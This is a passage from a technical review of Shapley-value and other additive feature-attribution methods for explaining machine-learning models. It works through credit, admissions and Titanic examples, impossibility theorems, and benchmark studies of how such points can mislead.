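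But the models respond differently to changes in x₂. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the first model's score from 3 to 1 and the second's from 3 to 2. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first model's score by 2 and the second's by 1. A reader can't tell from the points how the score will change.

The score is 3 above the average, and under the four axioms each input's share is 1. Averaged over all orders, x₂ adds 1 to the score. The points don't imply that changing x₂ alone would change the score by 1, or that x₂ and x₁ matter equally to someone who can change only one of them. A rejected loan applicant who sees the points in a notice could easily draw either conclusion.

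The difference can be larger than a factor of two. In another of their examples, an admissions model computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for two departments, and admits applicants who score above zero. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both inputs are independent and have a mean of zero, her Shapley values for gender and department are both zero. Knowing either input alone raises the expected score from 0 to 1, and adding the other brings it back to 0, so each input's two effects average to zero.

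### The case for Shapley values

Anyone who wants one number per input has to divide the interactions somehow, and most alternatives to Shapley values look arbitrary. Lundberg and Lee start from explanations that add points for the inputs that are present. They require that the points be complete, that missing inputs get zero, and that the points be consistent. Consistency, a reasonable demand of any measure of influence, means that if a model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same in every context, that input's points don't fall. They conclude that only Shapley values meet all three requirements for a given way of replacing absent inputs. LIME's weights are based on rules of thumb, and with those weights it can violate completeness or consistency.

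They leave out symmetry, which they consider redundant. But a method that always switches inputs in alphabetical order would also satisfy the three properties as they state them. It would give the borrower in the first example −0.7 for age of file and −0.9 for utilisation. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) excludes such methods by including a symmetry condition in its version of the theorem. Uniqueness therefore requires treating inputs alike, which few people would object to when there is no reason to prefer one order.

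A second argument doesn't depend on axioms. Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem, in which one looks for the points that best predict v for every on-off combination of inputs:

minimise Σ over S of w(S) × [v(S) − v(none) − sum of the points in S]²

w(S) = (d − 1) / [number of sets of size |S| × |S| × (d − |S|)]

The sum leaves out the empty and full sets, where the fit must be exact. Among all complete lists of points, Shapley values fit the model's behaviour around one case best, with the smallest weighted squared error. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses this regression to estimate all the points together from a sample of combinations, and needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy.

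The best fit can still be poor. For three inputs, all six sets in the sum have the same weight, and for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ the points 1, 1 and 1 predict four of the eight combinations in the table incorrectly, each by 1. The same points predict all eight correctly for x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The weights are also open to question, because Lundberg and Lee derived them to produce Shapley values. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. An evaluator who cares about removing half the inputs would choose other weights and get other points.

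Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, separate the method's mathematical properties from its suitability for the purposes people have in mind. They find problems with both, and argue that attempts to fix the mathematical problems make the method more complicated. The distinction is useful even to someone who accepts the four axioms, because none of them guarantees that a Shapley value gives the effect of changing an input, which an applicant needs to know when deciding what to change.

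### When the points are the model's own terms

For an additive model there is no interaction to divide. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values then return the model's own shape functions, each measured from its average. The theorem holds under either of two conditions:

- The value function uses independent draws. The inputs may depend on each other in any way.
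- The value function uses conditional draws, and the inputs are independent.

With independent draws, switching on input i replaces the average of its term with the term's value for the applicant. The other terms don't change, so the effect is the same whatever order the inputs are switched on in. On the worked card, the applicant with 531 points therefore gets the same shortfalls as in the earlier comparison with the average applicant. The same reasoning applies to a fixed reference, with its entries in place of the averages.

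Bordt and von Luxburg tested this by training a GAM on census data about travel and running the standard version of Kernel SHAP on it. The Shapley values for one input lay almost exactly on the model's shape function, including its steps. On a scorecard, Shapley values therefore give the height of a step and contain no information about how close the applicant is to the next one. This contradicts the common idea that they describe a model's slope near the case.

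Conditional draws need the independence condition, as the earlier linear model with correlated inputs showed. For x₁ + x₂ with normally distributed inputs, means of zero, equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the points for x₁ are

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2) x₁ − (ρ/2) x₂

With a correlation of 0.8, a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gets 1.4 points for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂, while the model's own terms are 1 and 0. Since the points for x₁ change with x₂, one can't plot them as a function of x₁ alone, even though the model is a simple additive one.

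For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg show what the points contain:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (pair terms with i) + ⅓ (triple terms with i) + … + (1/d) (the term with all inputs)

The terms come from a decomposition like the functional ANOVA, with v in place of the averages. In the three-input example, x₁ has a term of 1, the pair x₂ and x₃ has a term of 2, and all other terms are zero. Dividing the pair's term equally between x₂ and x₃ gives each of the three inputs a Shapley value of 1. An input that appears in several interactions can also get zero points if its shares have different signs and cancel.

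An explanation can keep more of this information by including more terms. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign points to every set of up to n inputs. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they are the full decomposition. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the 2-Shapley values are 1 for x₁, 2 for the pair x₂ and x₃, and 0 for everything else, which distinguishes this model from x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The recovery theorem extends to these values under the same conditions. If the model's largest interaction involves n inputs, n-Shapley values recover a correct additive representation of the model, as do other interaction indices such as Faith-Shap.

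The same kind of problem returns if the model contains a larger interaction than the explanation allows. For x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, setting n = 2 gives each pair 1/2 and each single input −1/6. These values add up to 1, as they should, but a reader could conclude that each input on its own lowers the score, which it never does.

Higher-order effects are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard function, which has a single interaction among k inputs and no other effects. With too few random draws, the estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist. For three inputs, these disappeared with enough draws. For seven, the method reliably detected the interaction, but a precise estimate would have required too many draws to be practical.

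### Using an additive model to check the points

Bordt and von Luxburg start from Shapley values and arrive at additive models. Enouen and Liu go the other way and train an additive model that produces Shapley values. For each training case, their method, InstaSHAP, hides a random set of inputs, with the same weights as in the regression above. The model may then use only the terms whose inputs are all visible:

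minimise the average of [v(S) − Σ g_T(x_T)]², over all terms T whose inputs are in S

The target v(S) is the original model's expected output given the visible inputs. In ordinary training, where every input is visible, a model can shift part of a main effect into a pair term without changing any prediction. Hiding inputs prevents this, because the main effect has to predict well when the other input is missing. One pass through the trained model then gives all the terms, and dividing each term equally among its inputs gives the Shapley values. An earlier method, FastSHAP, also trains a network to output the points quickly, but lets the points for each input depend on all the other inputs. In simulations with ten inputs in correlated pairs, InstaSHAP approximated the true Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

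Enouen and Liu also propose training a GAM on the same data as a check before trusting Shapley values for a complicated model. If the GAM matches the complicated model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, one can generally trust the points. Otherwise, the complicated model probably uses interactions that the points obscure. Enouen and Liu compared neural networks with additive models on three datasets.

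| Data | Measure | Neural network | GAM | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals per hour | Error relative to variance (low is good) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species on a plot of land | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Birds in photographs, 200 species | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Birds in photographs, 37 families | Accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

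In the bicycle data, the main interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day. Shapley values showed this pattern but mixed it with other effects, while the additive model with 20 interaction terms displayed it separately. The problem in the tree data is different, because the inputs overlap. Altitude and soil type both help predict the species, but they carry some of the same information because alpine soils occur only at high altitudes. Separate plots make them look like independent evidence. On both datasets, an additive model with interactions was slightly more accurate than the network, which supports Rudin's case for interpretable models.

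For the photographs, the GAM added contributions from separate patches, and the versions with interactions allowed neighbouring patches to combine. Even with blocks of three by three patches, a gap of 18 percentage points remained in identifying species. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the network, though they acknowledge that a better design might close some of the gap. The result is good evidence that this task needs interactions, but it doesn't measure the error in the points for any particular photograph.

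Passing the check is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can be equally accurate without making the same predictions. Reproducing the predictions is a stricter test, but a close overall fit can hide large errors in rare cases, as with the agreeing coins. Correlated inputs cause a further problem for the conditional draws that Enouen and Liu use. They prove that, under correlation, some additive functions have interaction terms in their decomposition. One is x₁ + x₂, which a GAM reproduces perfectly, yet its conditional Shapley values were 1.4 and −0.4 where its terms were 1 and 0. Failing the check is a good reason for caution, but someone who wants the model's own terms also has to consider the value function.

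### Measuring what the points leave out

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues measure the lost information for each input of a single prediction. Their Shapley residual starts from the on-off combinations, which form the corners of a cube with one dimension per input. Moving along an edge switches on one input. For input i, one lists the change in v along each edge that switches on i, and writes zero for all other edges. Then one looks for numbers vᵢ at the corners whose differences along the edges come as close as possible to this list, by least squares. The difference in vᵢ between the full and the empty corner is the Shapley value. The residual is the part of the list that vᵢ can't reproduce:

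residual of i = listed changes − differences in vᵢ

If input i always has the same effect, suitable numbers exist and the residual is zero, as it is for x₁ in x₁ + 2x₂x₃. Switching on x₂ in this model changes the score by 0, 2, 0 and 2 along its four edges. The squares of these changes add up to 8 and those of the residual to 2, so the additive summary misses a quarter of the total. The same is true of x₃. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ add up to zero, which means that these two inputs interact only with each other. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, all residuals are zero, so the residuals distinguish the two models, which have the same points.

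A residual comes from interactions in the model if the value function uses independent draws, but it can also come from dependence in the data if the value function uses conditional draws. For example, with conditional draws, the model x₁ + 3x₂ and a correlation of 0.5, a case with both inputs at 1 gets 1.5 and 2.5 points. Both residuals have a length of 1, although the model contains no interaction. With conditional draws, a large residual therefore shows that the points differ from the effects of changing one input, but not whether the difference comes from the model or the data.

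Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues also tried residuals on a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the tree gives a probability of 1%, compared with 24% on average. This light level raises the expected probability from 24% to 40% if the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 25% to 1% if the hour is known. Light's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −4 percentage points, which makes light look almost irrelevant, but its large residual indicates that it does affect the prediction.

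Computing residuals this way requires the value of v for every combination of inputs, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 inputs. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues have not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they expect some readers to find residuals as hard to interpret as the Shapley values.

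## The impossibility arguments against additive attributions

In the office example, an interaction made the points for light misleading, but points can also mislead without an interaction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of models, an input's points may contain no information about how the model responds to small changes in that input. Two other impossibility arguments concern using points to rank inputs.

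### Inferring local behaviour from points

Suppose someone sees an applicant's points and wants to know whether the score rises or falls with utilisation near the applicant's current value. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. A test looks at the points and either keeps the first hypothesis (the score rises) or rejects it in favour of the second (the score falls), possibly with some randomness. Two numbers measure its quality:

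specificity = lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis, over all models for which the second is true

A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the points and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem has four premises:

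1. The attribution is complete, so the points add up to the score minus the average score over the reference.
2. The attribution is linear. If the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the points it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. Some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
4. The class of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and continue in straight pieces elsewhere.

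It follows that specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1, so no test based on the points does better than guessing. SHAP with independent draws meets the first two premises. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the case, also meets them under mild conditions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the fourth premise. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional draws but haven't proved one.

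A small example illustrates the main idea of the proof. Two credit models are each a sum of one-input functions, and they differ only in the function for credit utilisation. The applicant uses 50% of their available credit and the reference customer uses 10%.

| Utilisation | 10% (reference) | 40% | 50% (applicant) | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term in model A | 0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Term in model B | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

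By linearity, the points for utilisation depend only on the model's utilisation term, and by completeness they equal that term's value at 50% minus its value at 10%. Every complete and linear method therefore gives utilisation −0.4 points in both models. But reducing utilisation to 40% raises the log-odds by 0.1 in model A and lowers them by 0.3 in model B. A test that uses only these points has the same input for both models, so it rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability, r, for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r, so their sum is at most 1.

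Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours. They leave the model as it is near the case and change its slope further away until the average over the reference gives the desired points. For example, if model B's term at 10% were −2.4, utilisation would get +2 points, even though the term would be unchanged between 40% and 60%.

The models in their proof are sums of one-input functions everywhere, so the failure doesn't require interactions. It happens because the points depend on the model's behaviour at the reference, which can be unrelated to its behaviour near the applicant. An additive model avoids the problem only if the reader can see its shape functions. An applicant who gets a list of points without the table is in the same position as someone reading an attribution.

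### How far the result reaches

The fourth premise excludes many simple models. In a linear model, dividing an input's points by its distance from the reference average gives the coefficient, unless that distance is zero. The usual scorecard rule that risk must move in one direction would exclude model B, so an applicant would know that lower utilisation can't reduce the score. The applicant would know this from that rule, not from the points, which still don't show whether a small reduction in utilisation is enough to reach the next range.

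A class of models can also be too simple for the theorem to apply and still cause errors. Bilodeau and colleagues consider scores of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and n is at least 2. They explain the score at x = 1, using a reference in which x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. The points then have the opposite sign to the model's slope for at least 28% of draws of a. For instance, x² − x is 0 and rising at x = 1, but if x² averages 0.6 in the reference, the average score is 0.6 and the input gets −0.6 points.

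Another objection is that sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values over all models in the class, and training may never produce models like those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time, up and down, by up to 10% of its range. This gave the true answers to two questions: whether increasing the input raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

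SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tabular data, simpler local methods, including LIME and the model's slope at the case, sometimes did much better. On images, no method did clearly better than guessing. The results were similar for neighbourhoods spanning 1% to 50% of an input's range.

The first question was a harsh test of SHAP because the experiment predicted that increasing an input would raise the output if the input's points exceeded a threshold. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, an input below its average gets negative points, although increasing it raises the output. If values are spread evenly around the average, this rule would do no better than guessing, even on linear models. The problem disappears when the reference is each input's minimum, which may explain why Integrated Gradients generally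 did better with that reference than with the average. The theorem also covers tests that correct for an input's distance from the reference, but the experiment doesn't show how well those tests would work on trained networks.

One can also reply that points were never meant to describe small changes. In the example, −0.4 is the correct difference between using 50% and 10% of the available credit in both models. The theorem doesn't contradict this, but it does apply when people use points to draw conclusions about nearby changes, as some researchers do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

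Someone with access to the model can answer such questions by running it. One more run shows what happens if utilisation falls from 50% to 40%. Searching a whole range takes more runs, and a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 0.01 for every 0.01 change in an input, and the question is whether increasing that input by up to 0.05 has no effect or raises the output by at least 0.01 somewhere. Five evenly spaced runs are enough to tell, because such a rise would keep the output above its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide.

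The number of runs needed grows quickly if several inputs can change together. For ten inputs and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random runs would detect a change over 90% of the time. Their formula assumes that the affected region lies well inside the range. If it lies in a corner, the search could need about a thousand times as many runs. The outputs of scorecards and tree ensembles jump, so their rate of change has no limit, but one can read the locations of the jumps from the table or the trees.

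### Inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare points with logical explanations of a classifier's output. They look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take, and keep only sets from which no input can be dropped. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. Their argument runs as follows:

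1. People use Shapley values to judge how important each input was for a prediction.
2. An irrelevant input has no importance for the prediction, because every guarantee that includes it still holds without it.
3. For some classifiers, an irrelevant input gets more points than a relevant one.
4. Shapley values can therefore mislead people about which inputs were important.

In one of their examples, the model returns x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. The input being explained has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this output, and no other minimal set of values does, so x₃ is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation uses v, the average output when the unknown inputs are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

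| Known inputs | v |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/4 |
| x₃ | 3/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 |

Learning x₃ raises v by 1/4 if nothing else is known or only x₂ is known, and has no effect once x₁ is known. The Shapley value of x₃ is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/8. The values for x₁ and x₂ are −1/4 and −3/8. The irrelevant input x₃ gets a nonzero value, though one smaller in magnitude than those of the relevant inputs.

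With four inputs, an irrelevant input can get the largest points, ignoring sign. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a bank account and at least one of three kinds of security, and refuses someone with an account but no security. The three missing securities guarantee the refusal, so the account is irrelevant. Under the same assumptions as before, each missing security gets −15/64 and the account gets +17/64, so a reader who ranks inputs by the size of their points would put the account first. Listing only negative points would avoid this mistake here, but irrelevant inputs can also get negative points.

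*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings of this kind exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. The paper leaves open how such functions are distributed, so its proof doesn't establish how often the problem affects models people use.

### Whether irrelevant inputs should get zero points

The second premise is the most open to dispute. In the three-input example, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 would switch the output to 1, but only because x₃ is 1. Someone deciding whether to change x₁ therefore needs to know x₃, even though x₃ does not help guarantee the current output. Logical relevance is one meaning of importance, and it fits claims that certain inputs are enough to produce a decision.

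The same conflict occurs on the worked card, whose points nobody disputes. Suppose the cutoff is 590. An applicant with low utilisation, a late payment more than 24 months ago and a five-year-old credit file scores 560 + 23 + 0 + 0 = 583 and is refused. The payment history and the file age together guarantee the refusal, because even the best utilisation can't raise the score above 583, but neither is enough alone. Utilisation is therefore irrelevant, yet it gets 23 points while the two relevant inputs get none. The points agree with the logical explanation if they are measured from the best value of each input, which is the right reference for questions about guarantees. The same applicant then gets 0 for utilisation, −17 for payment history and −14 for file age.

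Later papers attribute these counterexamples to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. SHAP's value function is the expected output, which an input can change without helping to guarantee any particular output. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that each application needs a value function suited to it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) lists properties that a value function should have to avoid the problem. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function and replaces it with one modelled on Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 measure of a voter's power, which is based on how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

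One can apply this idea by setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. An irrelevant input never changes this v, so it gets a score of zero under the dummy axiom. Every relevant input gets a positive score. In the bank account example, each missing security gets 1/3 and the account gets 0. In the three-input example, x₁ and x₂ get 1/2 each.

These corrected scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how far the model's score is from the reference or distinguish a narrow refusal from a clear one. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the proposed value functions are also at least as hard to compute as the earlier ones, although simple changes to the SHAP software achieve some of the desired properties.

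### Rankings when inputs are correlated

The third argument concerns what happens when someone retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. They measure an input's importance in a model by a single number, such as its average absolute Shapley value over many cases, and define the three terms in their own way:

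- Faithful: the ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of inputs, with no ties. This has nothing to do with points adding up to a total.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income than on savings, and another run produces a model that relies more on savings. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking then puts income first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second, which completes the proof.

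The only assumption is that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They justify it by symmetry. If two inputs play the same role in the data, swapping them in any model gives another model that predicts equally well on average but ranks them in the opposite order. This argument would apply even to two independent inputs with equal effects. Correlation matters because it can make rankings unstable even when the effects differ.

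Their experiments illustrate both conditions. They trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours, each with a different random seed. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed order of importance between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and changed order only 2% of the time. Part of the instability came from using different test cases for each model. When all models used the same test cases, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

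It is less clear how different two effects must be for their ranking to become stable. For simulated inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the preprint reports reversals 48% of the time in one experiment and none in a more detailed one.

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, DASH, averages each input's importance over many independently trained models. Because two averages are almost never exactly equal, they use a statistical test to decide which inputs to report as tied:

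Z = |average difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)

A pair with Z below 1.96 counts as a tie. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the most unstable pair in the tumour data, reversals still occurred 30% of the time with 25 models. The preprint reports none with 50, probably because there were only 50 models to draw from and the same average was compared with itself. According to its formula, reducing reversals for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

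Someone explaining one fixed model can reject the demand for stability. If two models use their inputs differently, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about at least one. DASH leaves the lender's model unchanged, so its averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce and may be wrong about the model that scored a particular applicant. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that these are different goals and suggest that someone debugging a single model report that model's own points, with a warning about instability.

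The theorem also applies to additive models, because two scorecards can rank two credit bureaus' figures in opposite orders even when the figures always agree. The proof also works for the points given to a single applicant, if two models order those points differently.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check supports the theorem's logic but can't show that trained models meet its assumption. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although SHAP has both properties. No outside assessment of the preprint appears to have been published.

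### What the theorems leave possible

| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | A test that reliably infers local behaviour from complete and linear points, for every model in a rich class | Reading the shape functions, using the slope for very small changes, or running the model on the changed case |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | Relying on Shapley values of the expected output to identify the inputs that guarantee a prediction | Finding those inputs directly, or using a value function based on guarantees |
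| Caraker and colleagues | A single ranking without ties that is faithful to models that disagree | Ranking the inputs of one fixed model, or averaging over models and allowing ties |

A lender with a fixed scorecard and an open table of points can answer all three kinds of question exactly, once it has chosen a reference for the ranking. A complicated model needs a separate calculation for each kind, and a single column of points can't replace all of them.

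## Tests of additive explanations against models

The theorems prove that points can mislead, but not how often or by how much. To find out, researchers compare explanations with something they already know about the model. Tan and colleagues tried this with their altered bicycle data, but they knew only what the data contained, not what the network had learned from them. The unexpected second bump in their results could therefore have been an error in the explanation or a real feature of the network.

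In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoid this problem by explaining models whose formulas they know. They can then calculate each term's true contribution and compare it with the points.

### Models with known formulas

Most of Carmichael and Scheirer's test models were random formulas, about 2,000 in all, with between 2 and 1,024 inputs. An example is x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. Some formulas had only single-input terms, and others also had interactions among two or three inputs. The inputs were independent random numbers. They also trained GAMs on real data, as well as neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks, each receiving only one or a few inputs.

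The tests covered five explanation methods: LIME, SHAP with independent draws, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that estimates conditional draws. MAPLE fits a linear model to cases that a tree ensemble treats as similar to the explained one. Partial dependence fixes one input at its value in the explained case and averages the model's predictions over the data.

If a model has one term for two inputs but the explanation gives each input its own points, the points can't be compared directly with the term. The researchers therefore group inputs that share a term and compare only the group's total, so the test doesn't check how a method divides an interaction between inputs. In the earlier example of heavy credit use and a short credit file, the Shapley values of −0.45 and −1.15 would pass because they add up to −1.6, but so would 0 and −1.6.

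The table gives the average error on real data as a cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the list of explained contributions and the list of true ones. The distance is 0 if the two lists are proportional, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if every sign is reversed.

| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
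| Boston house prices | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO home-equity credit | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO home-equity credit | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

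SHAP was almost exact on the models of house prices and COMPAS, which consisted mostly of single-input terms. This agrees with Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem that Shapley values with independent draws return the terms of an additive model. SHAP's largest error was on the digits, where every term combined two pixels. A distance of 0.049 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for 0.001. On the credit GAM, LIME's points were almost unrelated to the true contributions.

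For the random formulas, the errors of all five methods grew with the number of inputs, the number of interactions and the number of inputs per interaction. SHAP's errors were the smallest. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail, especially on models with interactions, and that one shouldn't expect them to do better on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions than the models tested.

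This conclusion goes too far for SHAP. Suppose a model is a sum of parts that have no inputs in common. By linearity and the dummy axiom, the inputs in each part get the Shapley values they would get if that part were the whole model. By completeness, these values add up to the part's output minus its average. The test compares only totals, and the researchers add the average back, so exact Shapley values computed with independent draws would have no error here, however strong the interactions. SHAP's errors must therefore come from the computation. For example, the software replaced missing inputs using a summary of the data in 100 clusters, and with many inputs it can try only a tiny fraction of the on-off combinations. These errors matter to users of the software, but they are little evidence of whether additive points can describe interactions.

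The comparison also favours SHAP over LIME and MAPLE. The researchers add the averages of the true contributions, which they know from the formula, to SHAP's points, while for LIME and MAPLE they multiply each coefficient by the input's value. If a term is e^x and x is 0, the true contribution is 1 and LIME's is 0, even if LIME has correctly included the 1 in its constant. The zero point is a convention, as on a scorecard, so some of the measured error may only reflect a different choice of zero. The researchers did find that some explanations gave curves with the right shape at the wrong height. They reply that such shifts matter when people rank inputs by their points.

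SHAPR's results on real data need a similar qualification, because conditional draws aren't meant to recover a model's own terms when inputs are correlated. The random formulas had independent inputs, so SHAP and SHAPR should have agreed on them. But SHAPR did much worse on interactions, which suggests that it estimated the conditional draws poorly.

The averages omit some of the failures. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas and SHAPR for 40%, compared with 91% for SHAP. Some methods created inputs for which a formula had no valid value, and others ran out of time or memory. LIME's average error fell as the number of inputs grew only because the average left out the harder formulas, on which LIME had failed.

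A method that does well on average can still explain individual predictions badly. In their worst explanations of the digit network, all five methods gave some contributions the wrong sign. A method can also do well on average across inputs but poorly on an important one. The Boston data contain an input based on the share of Black residents in each town. For the network, the typical error in this input's contribution, relative to the spread of its true values, was 0.13 with SHAP, 1.68 with SHAPR, 3.04 with LIME and 3.59 with MAPLE. Someone using one of the last three to check the network for racial bias could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

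### How many explanations contain interactions

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, look for interactions directly. They begin with a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic and gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance. The table compares several explanations of this prediction, including two from Break Down, a method that switches the inputs to the boy's values in a single order. Shapley values average Break Down's results over all orders.

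| Input | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −0.07 | +0.48 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Age | +0.81 | +0.27 | +0.41 | −0.16 |
| Sex | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +0.41 |

Second class slightly lowers the predicted chance of survival if age is unknown, since most passengers in second class were adults. Once age is known, second class raises the prediction by 48 percentage points, because many children travelled in third class. SHAP's single value of +0.24 for second class doesn't show that the effect depends on the order in which the inputs become known. LIME and SHAP give opposite signs to all three inputs, but this may only be because LIME's weights describe the chance of death. Being male would then raise the risk, and being a small child would lower it.

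To find such cases automatically, Gosiewska and Biecek apply the four-value test to the model's average predictions with both, only one (each in turn), or neither of two inputs fixed at the explained case's values.

iBreakDown sorts the effects of single inputs and the interactions between pairs of inputs from largest to smallest. It then works down the list, skipping any entry that contains an input it has already used. It therefore reports an interaction only if the interaction is larger than each input's separate effect.

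One paper applied iBreakDown to 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, explaining 50 predictions from each of four models per dataset. The models were a random forest and three boosted tree models, with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. Trees of depth 1 use only one input each, so their sum is an additive model. The paper states that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but its detailed counts give a much lower figure.

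| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 (additive) | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
| All models | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

The 71% figure is closer to 73%, the share of dataset and model combinations in which at least one of the 50 explanations had an interaction.

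The first row is a problem for the conclusion even at 36%, because an additive model has no interactions to find. Nearly all of these 205 cases come from four datasets. On spam email data, iBreakDown reported at least four interactions in every explanation of the additive model, but none for the model with trees of depth 2, which can contain interactions. The rate of false alarms isn't constant, so subtracting 15 percentage points from the other rows would not correct them.

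Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the false alarms to correlations in the data. But their algorithm computes the averages by writing the explained case's value into every row of the data, which makes the interaction exactly zero for an additive model, whatever the correlations. Another possible cause is that the benchmark explained probabilities, as the Titanic example does, while boosted classifiers add their trees in log-odds. The additive models would then have interactions in the output being explained, as the worked scorecard does. The selection rule also sets no minimum size, so a negligible interaction between two inputs that hardly matter counts as much as a large one.

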